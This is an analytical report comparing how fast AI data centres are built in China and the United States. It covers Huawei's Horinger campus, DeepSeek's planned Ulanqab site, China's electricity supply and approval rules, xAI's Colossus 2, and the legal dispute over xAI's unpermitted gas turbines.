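Industry figures for construction time are shorter than any of these. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives 6 to 12 months for a data centre in China, 12 to 24 in the United States and up to 30 in Europe. It also reports that a modular data centre in Ulanqab, which arrives in prefabricated sections, can be ready in 100 days.

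| Project | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, first AI building | Land clearing to running | 20 months |
| Horinger, average building | Start of shell to roughly full operation | About 24 months |
| Wuhu, one building | Construction to full operation | About 18 months |
| VNET Ulanqab, first building | Land clearing to running | 15 months |
| Caixin Global's figure for China | Construction cycle | 6 to 12 months |
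| Modular data centre in Ulanqab | Delivery | 100 days |

The industry figures probably leave out clearing the land, installing the servers, or both. They may also describe smaller buildings. A builder can truthfully promise to deliver a building in 100 days even if the customer needs many more months to get and install the chips.

### DeepSeek's planned gigawatt site

DeepSeek advertised for data-centre staff in Ulanqab in April 2026, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). Bloomberg later reported plans for a site of about 1 GW that could begin operating partially in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

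In August, DeepSeek and Ulanqab were still in talks and had not committed themselves, according to unnamed sources cited in *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily. Meanwhile, DeepSeek was renting a limited amount of equipment from local providers.

Bloomberg has since reported that DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there. TechNode adds that DeepSeek intends to run its models on the chips and has no current plans to train on them. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push* mentions component shortages.

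At about 0.5 H100e each, 160,000 chips would provide 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has now. The order equals half of all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, but it would fill less than a third of the planned gigawatt site. Epoch AI's forecast for Horinger's Building 6 implies about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 160,000 chips would need about 285 MW. If the gigawatt refers to IT power, filling the site would take about 560,000 chips.

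Other companies have announced similarly large sites. Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to a Bloomberg source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. Cottier and Bye searched and found nothing close to a gigawatt in operation, so the part switched on is probably much smaller than 1 GW.

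In Ulanqab, the energy company Envision has completed a 120,000-square-metre building that it says can run a million AI chips. That is two-thirds of the number Huawei is expected to make in 2026, so the figure is the building's capacity. China Daily does not report how many chips are installed.

### Official totals, and the Zhengzhou cluster

Ulanqab had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, with planned investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), Caixin Global reports. In October 2026 Xinhua quoted a local official as saying that 22 projects were under construction in one development zone, with nearly 30,000 workers.

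Electricity use is a better guide to what is running. Ulanqab's statistics bureau reported that internet data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier. That is an average of about 920 MW, including cooling and non-AI data centres. Together, the city's data centres draw about as much power as a single gigawatt campus would at full load.

Xinhua also reported that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity had nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. It did not give the bit length. The figure equals about 370,000 H100e if it is for 16-bit operations, but only about 180,000 if for 8-bit. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and VNET's campus alone add up to 204,000 H100e, so either the official figure is for 16-bit operations or at least one of the estimates is too high.

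Local targets are less reliable than these totals. 廉 (2026), writing in a newspaper of China's statistics bureau, reports that Hohhot had 125,000 petaflops and hoped to have more than 400,000 by the end of the year. That would be more than all of Inner Mongolia had in August.

China also has a large cluster in Zhengzhou, in the centre of the country. Li visited it in late August for the state-owned *Global Times*. Li's *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026) reports that the supercomputer maker Sugon had installed 100,000 Chinese AI cards in a hall of only about 2,000 square metres, and that the cluster had been running for more than a month. Sugon cools the cards by immersing them in liquid, which makes such dense packing easier.

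Li does not give the cards' processing power. Together they would match Horinger only if each had about 0.8 H100e, slightly more than Huawei's 910C. Li also reports, without citing a source, that the cluster could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for AI-generated text if it did nothing else.

### Why many halls are part-empty

Chinese operators have a lot of unused capacity. VNET had 1,007 MW of wholesale capacity in service in June 2026, and customers were using 73.9% of it, close to the 76% reported for Horinger. In late November, *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026) put VNET's unused capacity at 330 MW, up from 263 MW in June.

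A shortage of customers doesn't explain this. Customers had signed contracts for 96.3% of VNET's capacity, and the company took orders for another 862 MW in the first half of 2026, according to Quartr's *VNET Group (VNET) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Alibaba's cloud division, which runs nearly half of Ulanqab's data centres, ran out of space there after demand jumped in late 2023.

Most of the empty space is in new halls. VNET's older ones were 92.5% full. Sean reports that GDS, another large Chinese operator, takes about 12 months to fill a hall. If VNET fills its halls steadily over the same period, about half of the 333 MW it added in the year to June, or 167 MW, would still have been empty. The older halls would add about 50 MW, bringing the total to about 217 MW of the 263 MW that customers were not using.

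So part-empty halls are largely to be expected at a company that grows by half in a year. They are weak evidence of a chip shortage, although a shortage could be one reason customers take a year to move in. Rack occupancy also doesn't measure how hard the chips work. Even a fully equipped AI data centre typically draws only 60 to 80% of its power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

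Some older data centres did lack customers. From 2022 the government encouraged companies to build in inland provinces, where power is cheaper. Many of these sites stayed underused because local governments sent work to regions with more demand, according to Tech Edition's *China builds rival to US Project Stargate*. The government now wants to link such sites to others so they can resell spare capacity. 廉 writes that Hohhot still has to make better use of its computing power, and another article on the same newspaper page urges planners not to build blindly and leave resources idle.

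### What sets the pace

Chinese builders appear able to keep up with the supply of Chinese chips. Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million chips in 2026 would need roughly 2.3 to 2.7 GW of IT power, at 1.5 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. VNET alone had 585 MW under construction in June, about a quarter of that. Not all of its halls will contain AI chips, and imported chips need space too, but VNET is only one of many operators.

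Epoch AI identifies memory as the main limit on Huawei's output, and building data centres faster does not increase the memory supply. The plans for DeepSeek's site fit this account, because the chip order is small compared with the planned power and the order's timing depends on Huawei.

A shortage of money could also slow construction. Sean expects GDS to build about 12 billion yuan of data centres in 2026 but pay only 8.5 billion, leaving its suppliers to wait for the rest. Suppliers may accept this while orders are growing, but they can't extend credit indefinitely.

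The delays at particular buildings are harder to interpret. Building 4 at Horinger waited for cooling towers, and VNET's newer buildings in Ulanqab were still unfinished after about a year and a half. The builders may have been short of parts or labour, or the companies may have seen no reason to hurry without chips to install. Satellite images don't show which explanation is right.

Opening Building 4 sooner would still have added little to China's total compute. If Huawei had opened it as early as Building 1, Horinger would have gained 22,000 H100e of compute 11 months sooner. That would have taken about 29,000 910Cs, less than 4% of the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025, so Huawei could have found them. But as long as every Ascend has a buyer, sending those chips to Horinger would have left another customer's data centre without them.

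## China's electricity expansion and how it approves projects

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and added about ten times as much generating capacity that year. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that this "electron gap" threatens America's lead in AI. The capacity figures overstate the gap, though, because most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which usually generate well below their full capacity.

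### Capacity and actual output

A power plant's capacity is the most power it can deliver at any moment, and its generation is the energy it delivers over time. A one-gigawatt (GW) plant running at full power all year would generate 8.76 billion kWh. A solar farm in China with the same capacity generates about an eighth of that, because it produces nothing at night and little under heavy cloud.

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives capacity, generation and growth rates for each source. From these one can work out how much China added in 2025 and how hard each kind of plant ran:

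| Source | Capacity, end of 2025 (GW) | Added in 2025 (GW) | Generation in 2025 (billion kWh) | Average output as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1,202 | 315 | 1,173 | 13% |
| Wind | 640 | 119 | 1,128 | 22% |
| Thermal, mostly coal | 1,539 | 91 | 6,327 | 48% |
| Hydropower | 448 | 13 | 1,462 | 38% |
| Nuclear | 62 | 2 | 485 | 90% |
| Total | 3,891 | 540 | 10,575 | 33% |

Solar and wind made up 80% of the new capacity, and pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) reports that both additions were records. At the rates in the table, the new solar farms will deliver about 40 GW on average and the new wind farms about 26 GW.

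Growth in generation is therefore a fairer comparison. China generated about 480 billion kWh more in 2025 than in 2024. According to Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025*, American generation grew by 2.8%, which is about 120 billion kWh. China's increase was four times as large as the American one, not ten times. China could have generated more, because many of its coal plants were running well below capacity.

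The gap between US and Chinese capacity additions is also shrinking. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reports that the United States added 53 GW in 2025 and that developers planned 86 GW for 2026. China added about 150 GW in the first half of 2026, roughly half as much as a year earlier, and its solar additions fell by about two-thirds.

China expects to have 5,400 GW of capacity by 2030, according to *China's new energy roadmap shifts focus from capacity expansion to system building* (Zhang, 2026). That is about 1,500 GW more than at the end of 2025, or 300 GW a year, so planned growth is slower than in 2025.

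Wind and solar should account for more than 2,800 GW of the total and generate more than 4 trillion kWh a year, according to Xinhua's *China unveils five-year plan for renewable energy development* (2026). They would supply about 1.7 trillion kWh more than in 2025. But Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026) reports that officials expect demand to rise by about 600 billion kWh a year, or 3 trillion over the five years. Hydropower, nuclear, coal and gas would have to supply the other 1.3 trillion kWh of the increase.

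### How much power China has to spare

Electricity demand in China reached a record 1,551 GW on 14 July 2026, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). The country's thermal, hydro and nuclear plants had about 2,050 GW of capacity, 32% more than that. Some plants are always out for repairs, and reservoirs can run low. If a tenth of the thermal capacity and a third of the hydropower had been unavailable that day, China would still have had a margin of 13%, or about 200 GW, without counting wind, solar or batteries.

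Coal plants provide most of this margin. Thermal capacity rose by 6% in 2025 while thermal generation fell slightly, so these plants increasingly serve as backup. Building power stations that often stand idle is expensive, but they suit data centres, which need electricity day and night.

Data centres use only a small part of China's electricity supply. They consumed 166 billion kWh in 2024, an average of 19 GW, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). That was twice as much as in 2019. A research centre at the Beijing Institute of Technology, cited in China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026), expects 526 billion kWh by 2030. Consumption would then grow by an average of 60 billion kWh a year, about a tenth of the expected annual growth in national demand.

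The research centre projects that data centres will use 4.8% of China's electricity in 2030. But this implies total consumption of about 11 trillion kWh, hardly more than now. If demand grows as fast as officials expect, the share will be closer to 4%.

The 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei was expected to make in 2026 would draw no more than about 4 GW, even with cooling. China as a whole has enough electricity for them, though a particular site may have to wait for a power line or a substation.

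### Moving electricity from west to east

Much of China's wind and sunshine is in the north and west, while most of its factories and people are in the east. Xinhua Silk Road counts 46 ultra-high-voltage lines carrying power between these regions. These lines lose less energy over long distances than ordinary ones.

When the lines are full, or when the sun is strong and demand is low, grid operators tell wind and solar plants to reduce their output. This is called curtailment, and it leaves some capacity idle even in good weather. Batteries and pumped-storage plants, which pump water uphill and release it later, can store part of the surplus. By the end of 2025, China had more than 100 GW of batteries and other new storage, and 66 GW of pumped storage.

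Chinese power plants ran for an average of the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power in 2025, 312 fewer than the year before, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The growth of solar would have lowered the average by itself, because solar farms run for fewer hours than other plants and made up most of the new capacity. Curtailment may have added to the drop. Officials regard the grid as the next problem, and Zhang reports that the new five-year plan shifts the emphasis from building renewable plants to making the power system able to use them.

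### Who approves a power line

State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, both owned by the central government, run nearly all of China's transmission network. Every five years the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that also decides on chip imports, writes a national energy plan with the National Energy Administration. Provinces then write their own plans to match.

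A long transmission line between provinces must be in the national plan and then get approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). Provincial governments approve most of the shorter lines. The state plans the power stations, owns the company that builds the line and controls the land under it, so a line does not depend on many private owners agreeing.

Central planners can also coordinate power stations, power lines and data centres. In July 2026 they required developers, for the first time, to plan new data centres jointly with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

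### Who approves a data centre

A data centre goes through much the same steps as any other large building. KWM's *Data Centres APAC Regulatory Guide* (2025), by an international law firm, lists them:

1. The developer obtains the right to use the land. Companies in China cannot own land outright, so they acquire rights to use it for a fixed period.
2. It files the project with the local Development and Reform Commission, the NDRC's counterpart in the local government, and has the environmental effects assessed.
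3. It obtains a planning permit, for which it submits its design and land documents, and then a construction permit.
4. After construction, officials check the building against the approved plans, the fire rules and the terms of the land contract. The developer does its own environmental inspection and publishes the results.

The grid connection goes through its own feasibility study, approval, construction and final inspection. A company that rents data-centre services to others also needs a telecommunications licence, and the review takes up to 60 days, according to Bird & Bird's *Navigating Regulatory Regime of Data Centres in China (I)*. A company that builds a data centre for its own use does not need this licence.

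Chinese projects probably move quickly because local officials want them and control many of the approvals. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese towns and counties competing for data centres while American residents fight to keep them out. However, the construction times for the Inner Mongolia campuses are measured from when crews cleared the land, so they do not show how long the earlier approvals took.

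Officials can use the same powers to block a project. Beijing and Shanghai ban new data centres from their central districts. The local commission will not accept a filing for a site there, and KWM finds that a developer cannot get the site rezoned. Even adding server cabinets to an existing building in a banned zone may require a filing that officials are unlikely to accept.

### East Data, West Computing

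The government steers data centres inland through a programme called "East Data, West Computing", which it launched on 17 February 2022. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian think tank, compares it with earlier national projects that moved water, gas and electricity across China. The programme designates eight regions as computing hubs, which contain ten clusters of data centres. Horinger, where Huawei has its campus, is one of the clusters. Three of the hubs are in the east, around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong.

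Several provinces put senior officials in charge of their hubs and set targets for computing capacity. Guizhou, in the southwest, had 55,000 petaflops in 2024 and aimed for 150,000 by the end of 2025. By June 2024 the eight hubs had attracted 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment.

Western data centres mostly take work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis, while eastern ones handle work that needs a fast response, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. Moving the data can be expensive. Hanso reports that a one-gigabit-per-second private line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, and that for some jobs the line accounts for three-quarters of the total cost. Some routes are also indirect, such as the one from Qingyang, a cluster in Gansu province, which runs west to Lanzhou before turning east.

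These costs should matter little for training language models. Meituan trained LongCat on 35 trillion tokens, or roughly 140 terabytes at four bytes per token. One such line could carry that much in 13 days, for about 70,000 yuan ($10,000). Distance is a bigger drawback for video, or for services that constantly exchange data with users in the east.

### Zhongwei's solar and wind supply

Zhongwei, a city on the edge of the Tengger Desert in the Ningxia region, is another of the ten clusters. In May 2026 a 500-megawatt (MW) solar farm began directly supplying a China Mobile data centre there. Xinhua reports that a 1.5 GW wind farm about 40 kilometres to the south was due to connect in September, to provide power at night as well. A subsidiary of the state-owned power company China Datang operates both.

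The two projects should cover the cluster's yearly demand of 2.29 billion kWh, including planned data centres. That is an average of about 260 MW. At the average rates for Chinese solar and wind, the projects would deliver about 400 MW, about 50% more than the cluster needs. But on a calm night they would produce almost nothing, and the data centres would have to draw on the grid or on stored power.

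An engineer told Xinhua in August that green power already made up more than 80% of the electricity at the China Mobile facility. Solar panels alone could hardly supply that share in a building that runs all night, so the figure probably includes other renewable electricity that the company buys through the grid.

Direct supply reduces transmission losses and costs. The government wants more projects like Zhongwei's, partly to get around limits in the public grid, according to The News International's *China pilots direct renewable-power links for AI data centers* (2026). The capacity of Zhongwei's wind farm is nearly six times the cluster's average demand, which shows how much equipment a data centre needs to rely on variable power.

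### Efficiency and renewable energy rules

China restricts how data centres use electricity even though it has plenty. The main rule limits power usage effectiveness, which is the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its servers use. The national average was 1.5 in 2021. For the new programme, the government required a ratio below 1.25 in the east and 1.2 in the west. Going from 1.5 to 1.2 cuts a site's electricity use by a fifth without removing any servers.

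This measure covers only cooling and other overheads, so a data hall full of inefficient chips can still get an excellent score. The rule therefore does not penalise operators for using Huawei's power-hungry Ascend chips.

New data centres in the hubs must also get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. KWM gives the end of 2025 as the deadline, while the Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres, gives 2030 for hub regions in general. Operators can buy certificates to prove compliance, so a data centre can meet the target while running on coal power at night. The rule therefore probably adds some cost without delaying many projects.

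Water is a more local limit on data centres. KWM reports that those serving the government may use no more than 2.5 litres of water per kWh of server electricity, and Beijing and Shanghai have reportedly capped water use at particular sites.

### Duplicated building and other costs of speed

Local competition has produced data centres that few customers want. In 2025 an industry association in Beijing found that three inland clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei, were using only 34 to 41% of their rack space. The government had aimed for 60% by 2023. Many of the data centres stored data instead of processing it, and Chinese analysts began calling the programme "East Data, West Storage".

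Hanso attributes the surplus mainly to incentives. Local officials earned credit for construction, property investors needed somewhere to put their money, and some projects existed largely to collect subsidies. The data centres also differed in hardware and software, so operators could not easily send them work from the east. Most of these empty racks had no AI chips, so they are not spare AI capacity.

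The central government has tried to prevent this for years. In December 2021, the NDRC issued guidance against haphazard construction (Fan, 2021, *Green data centers in focus*). The later vacancies suggest the guidance had limited success. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed the equipment.

But the competition continues. In July 2026 Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, announced a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park in one of its small coastal towns. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan data centre. Chen reports that some experts expect overbuilding.

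Fast construction can also harm people who live on the land. China's largest power station, the Three Gorges Dam, displaced more than a million people. Residents can challenge the seizure of their land before a higher authority or in court. But Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a local government that wants a project has a strong advantage. Recent data-centre projects have often used emptier land. Zhongwei's solar farm covers desert dunes, and Dongguan plans to build on a barren island.

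### Electricity prices and subsidies

Solar power in China cost about 2 US cents per kWh in 2025, according to the economist Xie (*US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, 2026). Transmission from the western deserts to the east can double the cost, so Xie recommends putting data centres beside the solar farms. The 2 cents covers only generation, and a data centre that runs all night also has to pay for storage or backup power.

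Xie argues that electricity is the main cost of AI services, and that cheap power could therefore decide the competition with the United States. This seems to fit an industry estimate, reported by Xinhua, that electricity makes up 60 to 70% of a data centre's operating costs, but operating costs exclude the purchase of chips.

A data center paying 4 cents per kWh spends about $800 less a year to run a Huawei Ascend 950DT than a competitor paying 10 cents. That saving is 2% of the chip's price, which is more than $37,000. Each chip needs about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power, or 2.2 with cooling, so at 70% average load it uses about 13,000 kWh a year. That electricity costs roughly $530 at 4 cents per kWh.

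Electricity subsidies are worth correspondingly little. If a local government halved the power bills of companies that use Chinese chips, they would save about $265 a year per chip. Cheap electricity may persuade a company to choose Ningxia over Guangdong, but it does little to make an Ascend competitive with an Nvidia chip.

Local governments also offer tax refunds and grants. Heilongjiang province and some districts of Shanghai and Guangzhou pay a one-off reward of 1 million yuan, enough to buy about four of Huawei's chips, to companies officially recognized as green factories.

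Purchasing rules could do much more for Chinese chipmakers. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June officials were drafting a five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres using 80% domestic technology. Such a rule would guarantee Chinese chipmakers a large market. It would also make the network's growth depend on how many chips they can make, and Huawei already has more orders than it can fill.

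## Colossus 2 and other large American data centres: how fast they were built

The fastest American AI campuses have been built at least as quickly as the Chinese ones. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had its first chips running less than eight months after crews began clearing land, compared with 15 months for VNET's campus in Ulanqab and 20 for Huawei's at Horinger. But xAI, which built Colossus 2, started with a finished building and powered it with gas turbines that had no air permits.

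### Build times for four campuses

Epoch AI tracks three milestones at American sites. The first is the start of construction, which it dates from the first satellite images or permits that show land clearing or building work. The second is first operation, which it dates from the first sign that the site is drawing power or that a finished building has its cooling and power equipment in place. Without better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete. The third is 1 GW of power for the whole facility, which a site reaches with only about 710 to 830 MW of IT power.

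In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five campuses would pass 1 GW. The table compares four of those forecasts with Epoch AI's later logs for each site. The logs give only IT power, so the 1 GW dates are based on total power, estimated by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for Amazon's site and 1.4 for the others. These multipliers are Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling and other overheads.

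| Campus | Construction began | First operation | 1 GW | Forecast for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | June 2026 (16 months) | February 2026 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | March 2026 (25 months) | January 2026 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | November 2026 (29 months) | July 2026 |
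| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | April 2022 | September 2025 (41 months) | Not yet | May 2026 |

All four campuses missed their forecast dates. New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were about four months late. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts the fourth campus, Prometheus, at 676 MW of IT power at the end of November, and it will probably pass 1 GW between January and July 2027. The fifth campus, Microsoft's in Fayetteville, Georgia, was a borderline case due in March 2026. It has 636 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, so it is also still short of 1 GW.

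Delays of a few months are small for projects of this size, but the forecasts were for dates only two to eight months away. The Colossus 2 forecast followed xAI's own projection of 12 months. Epoch AI's projected completion dates in 2028 could easily be off by more.

Some of the dates in the table are also rough. Epoch AI gets high-resolution images only every few months, and permits show a project at one moment. Colossus 2 had about 690 MW of facility power in early April 2026 and 1,320 MW in mid-June, so it could have passed 1 GW at any time between 13 and 16 months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the November date for Abilene's last two buildings from the pace of earlier ones.

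The choice of starting point can matter even more. Amazon says it began construction at New Carlisle in September 2024 and had seven buildings running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the start to February 2024, when crews began clearing the land, and lists the same seven buildings as running in June 2025. The first phase therefore took 7 months by Amazon's account and 16 by Epoch AI's.

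Prometheus looks slow partly because Meta changed its plans. Meta began it as an ordinary data centre and turned it into an AI campus in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Meta then had the first building running within the year.

### Building Colossus 2

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had already built one large data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1. xAI set it up in a former Electrolux factory in 122 days, according to SemiAnalysis, quoted in OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*.

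For Colossus 2, xAI took over a building in the Whitehaven neighbourhood that was completed in 2023 and covers about a million square feet. It also bought the site of an old Duke Energy power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and later added a former logistics warehouse nearby, according to *Colossus 1 & 2* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing, next to the existing building, to 28 February 2025. By September xAI had installed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, and connected a battery facility. The first chips were running by 19 October.

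| Date | Nvidia chips | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | At least 440,000 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Not given | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| February 2027 (forecast) | Not given | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

The chip counts come from SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, and Epoch AI found enough cooling equipment in satellite images for that many chips. Musk's public statements were less reliable. In January 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI could see cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

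SemiAnalysis was also too optimistic about how fast Colossus 2 could grow. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, it counted six months to the first 200 MW, compared with about 15 months for similar clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, and thought the site could reach a gigawatt three months later. Going from the first cluster to a gigawatt took up to eight months.

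Colossus 2 is now the world's largest known AI data centre by both power and compute, according to Epoch AI. In early November, Cottier and Bye put its compute at about 14 times Horinger's. Its latest expansion raised that to 18 times. It has 40 to 46% as much compute as all the AI chips likely to be in China at the end of 2026.

xAI took over a finished building, which saved it part of the work that VNET and Huawei had to do, so its build time is not strictly comparable with theirs. New Carlisle and Abilene are a fairer comparison because their developers started from bare land. Both took about 16 months to first operation, which is within the Chinese range.

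### How developers avoid waiting for the grid

Utilities told xAI that connecting its first cluster, Colossus 1, to the grid would take years. The company instead started it in September 2024 using gas turbines on trailers. The grid connection came later and now supplies about 300 MW, so xAI has removed many of the turbines.

Colossus 2 still had no grid power in May 2026. Turbines in Southaven generate its electricity, which power lines carry across the state border. By July, the Southaven plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW, as much as some of Mississippi's largest power stations, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

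Batteries help small turbines power a large AI cluster. Thousands of chips can start or stop work at the same moment, which changes the demand for power faster than a turbine can adjust, and batteries absorb these swings. They can also cover a short gap if a turbine fails, but they do not add to the supply over a whole day.

Developers can also save time by using sites with an existing grid connection. Abilene already had a 200 MW substation from 2022, which the owner expanded in 2024. Epoch AI judges it was enough for the first two buildings, while the larger 1 GW substation was still unfinished in January 2026. Another Stargate project, at Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use a Foxconn factory's substation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

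A company that builds its own power station may still have to wait for equipment. The wait for the most efficient gas turbines was up to seven years, so Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, ordered 29 smaller ones based on jet engines. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Texas approved the first plant, with a capacity of 360 MW, six days after the application.

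On-site power is expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without its own power. Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. The extra $8 billion to $10 billion therefore equals about 8 to 12 months of revenue, so on-site power can be worth buying if it lets a data centre open at least a year sooner.

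The incentive is especially clear at Colossus. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, after an initial period at a lower rate, for compute at the two Memphis sites. A few weeks earlier SpaceX had agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines, which is less than two months of Anthropic's payments at the full rate.

On-site power does not always save time, though. New Carlisle, which uses the grid, took 25 months to reach 1 GW, while Abilene took 29. Cleanview cites a report in *The Information* that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Crusoe planned to finish Abilene's third and fourth buildings in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they started operating in May, but Cleanview wrote in June that they were not yet online.

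As Cleanview concludes, the first gigawatt data centre ran on grid power rather than jet engines. It was New Carlisle, which reached a gigawatt in March 2026. xAI's Colossus 2 was started a year later than New Carlisle but reached a gigawatt within three months of it, using only turbines. Unlike New Carlisle, it had no utility that could supply it in time.

Meta used tents at Prometheus to save time on the buildings, but then had to wait for power. A Meta tent project was the fastest in the 2025 data from SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite. But at Prometheus, the first tents looked structurally complete in May 2026 and started running only by the end of August, when part of the gas plant beside them was working. Another 12 tents looked finished in August but had no power. Epoch AI estimates that six of those started running in November and that the rest will wait for a third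 power plant, due in 2028.

### The dispute over xAI's turbines

At Colossus 1, local authorities permitted 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed as many as 35. The larger dispute is over Southaven, where Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines would not need air permits. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

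The company installed turbines from August. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. It said xAI had at least 27 turbines without permits and that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The group wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

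Cleanview counted 59 gas turbines in satellite images from mid-May. Emails from the regulator also showed 59, about twice what xAI had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). By July the state counted 69. The alleged emissions have also risen, to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

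xAI does have a permit for a different set of machines. In March 2026 the regulator approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 GW. Environmental lawyers appealed, and xAI had not installed any of them by May. That month the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order to shut down the temporary turbines. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

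People living near the plant complain mainly about noise. Taylor Logsdon, who has a house nearby, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake and that the family could not afford to move. Gaffney compares the sound to a plane constantly taking off, and found that a $7 million sound wall did little to reduce it. Residents have also filed a proposed class action over the noise and their home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

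In June the Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's model, Grok, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The court refused the department's request on 19 October. By 24 October the department had filed a claim against the NAACP itself, asking for a declaration that the department could end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

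On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that this view did not bind the court. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue, but it did not stop the turbines or impose a penalty. Colossus 2 expanded again in November.

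The regulator's exemption probably saved xAI at least five months. Mississippi issued the permanent permit in March 2026, five months after the first cluster started running. If xAI had waited for that permit before starting any turbines, the first cluster would have taken more than 12 months to start running instead of eight. That would still have been faster than New Carlisle or Abilene, so skipping the permit explains only part of the campus's speed.

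### Jensen Huang's three years

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a much longer estimate for American construction at a think-tank event in Washington on 3 December 2025. He said that "from breaking ground to standing up an AI supercomputer is probably about three years", whereas the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend" (CSIS transcript, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025).

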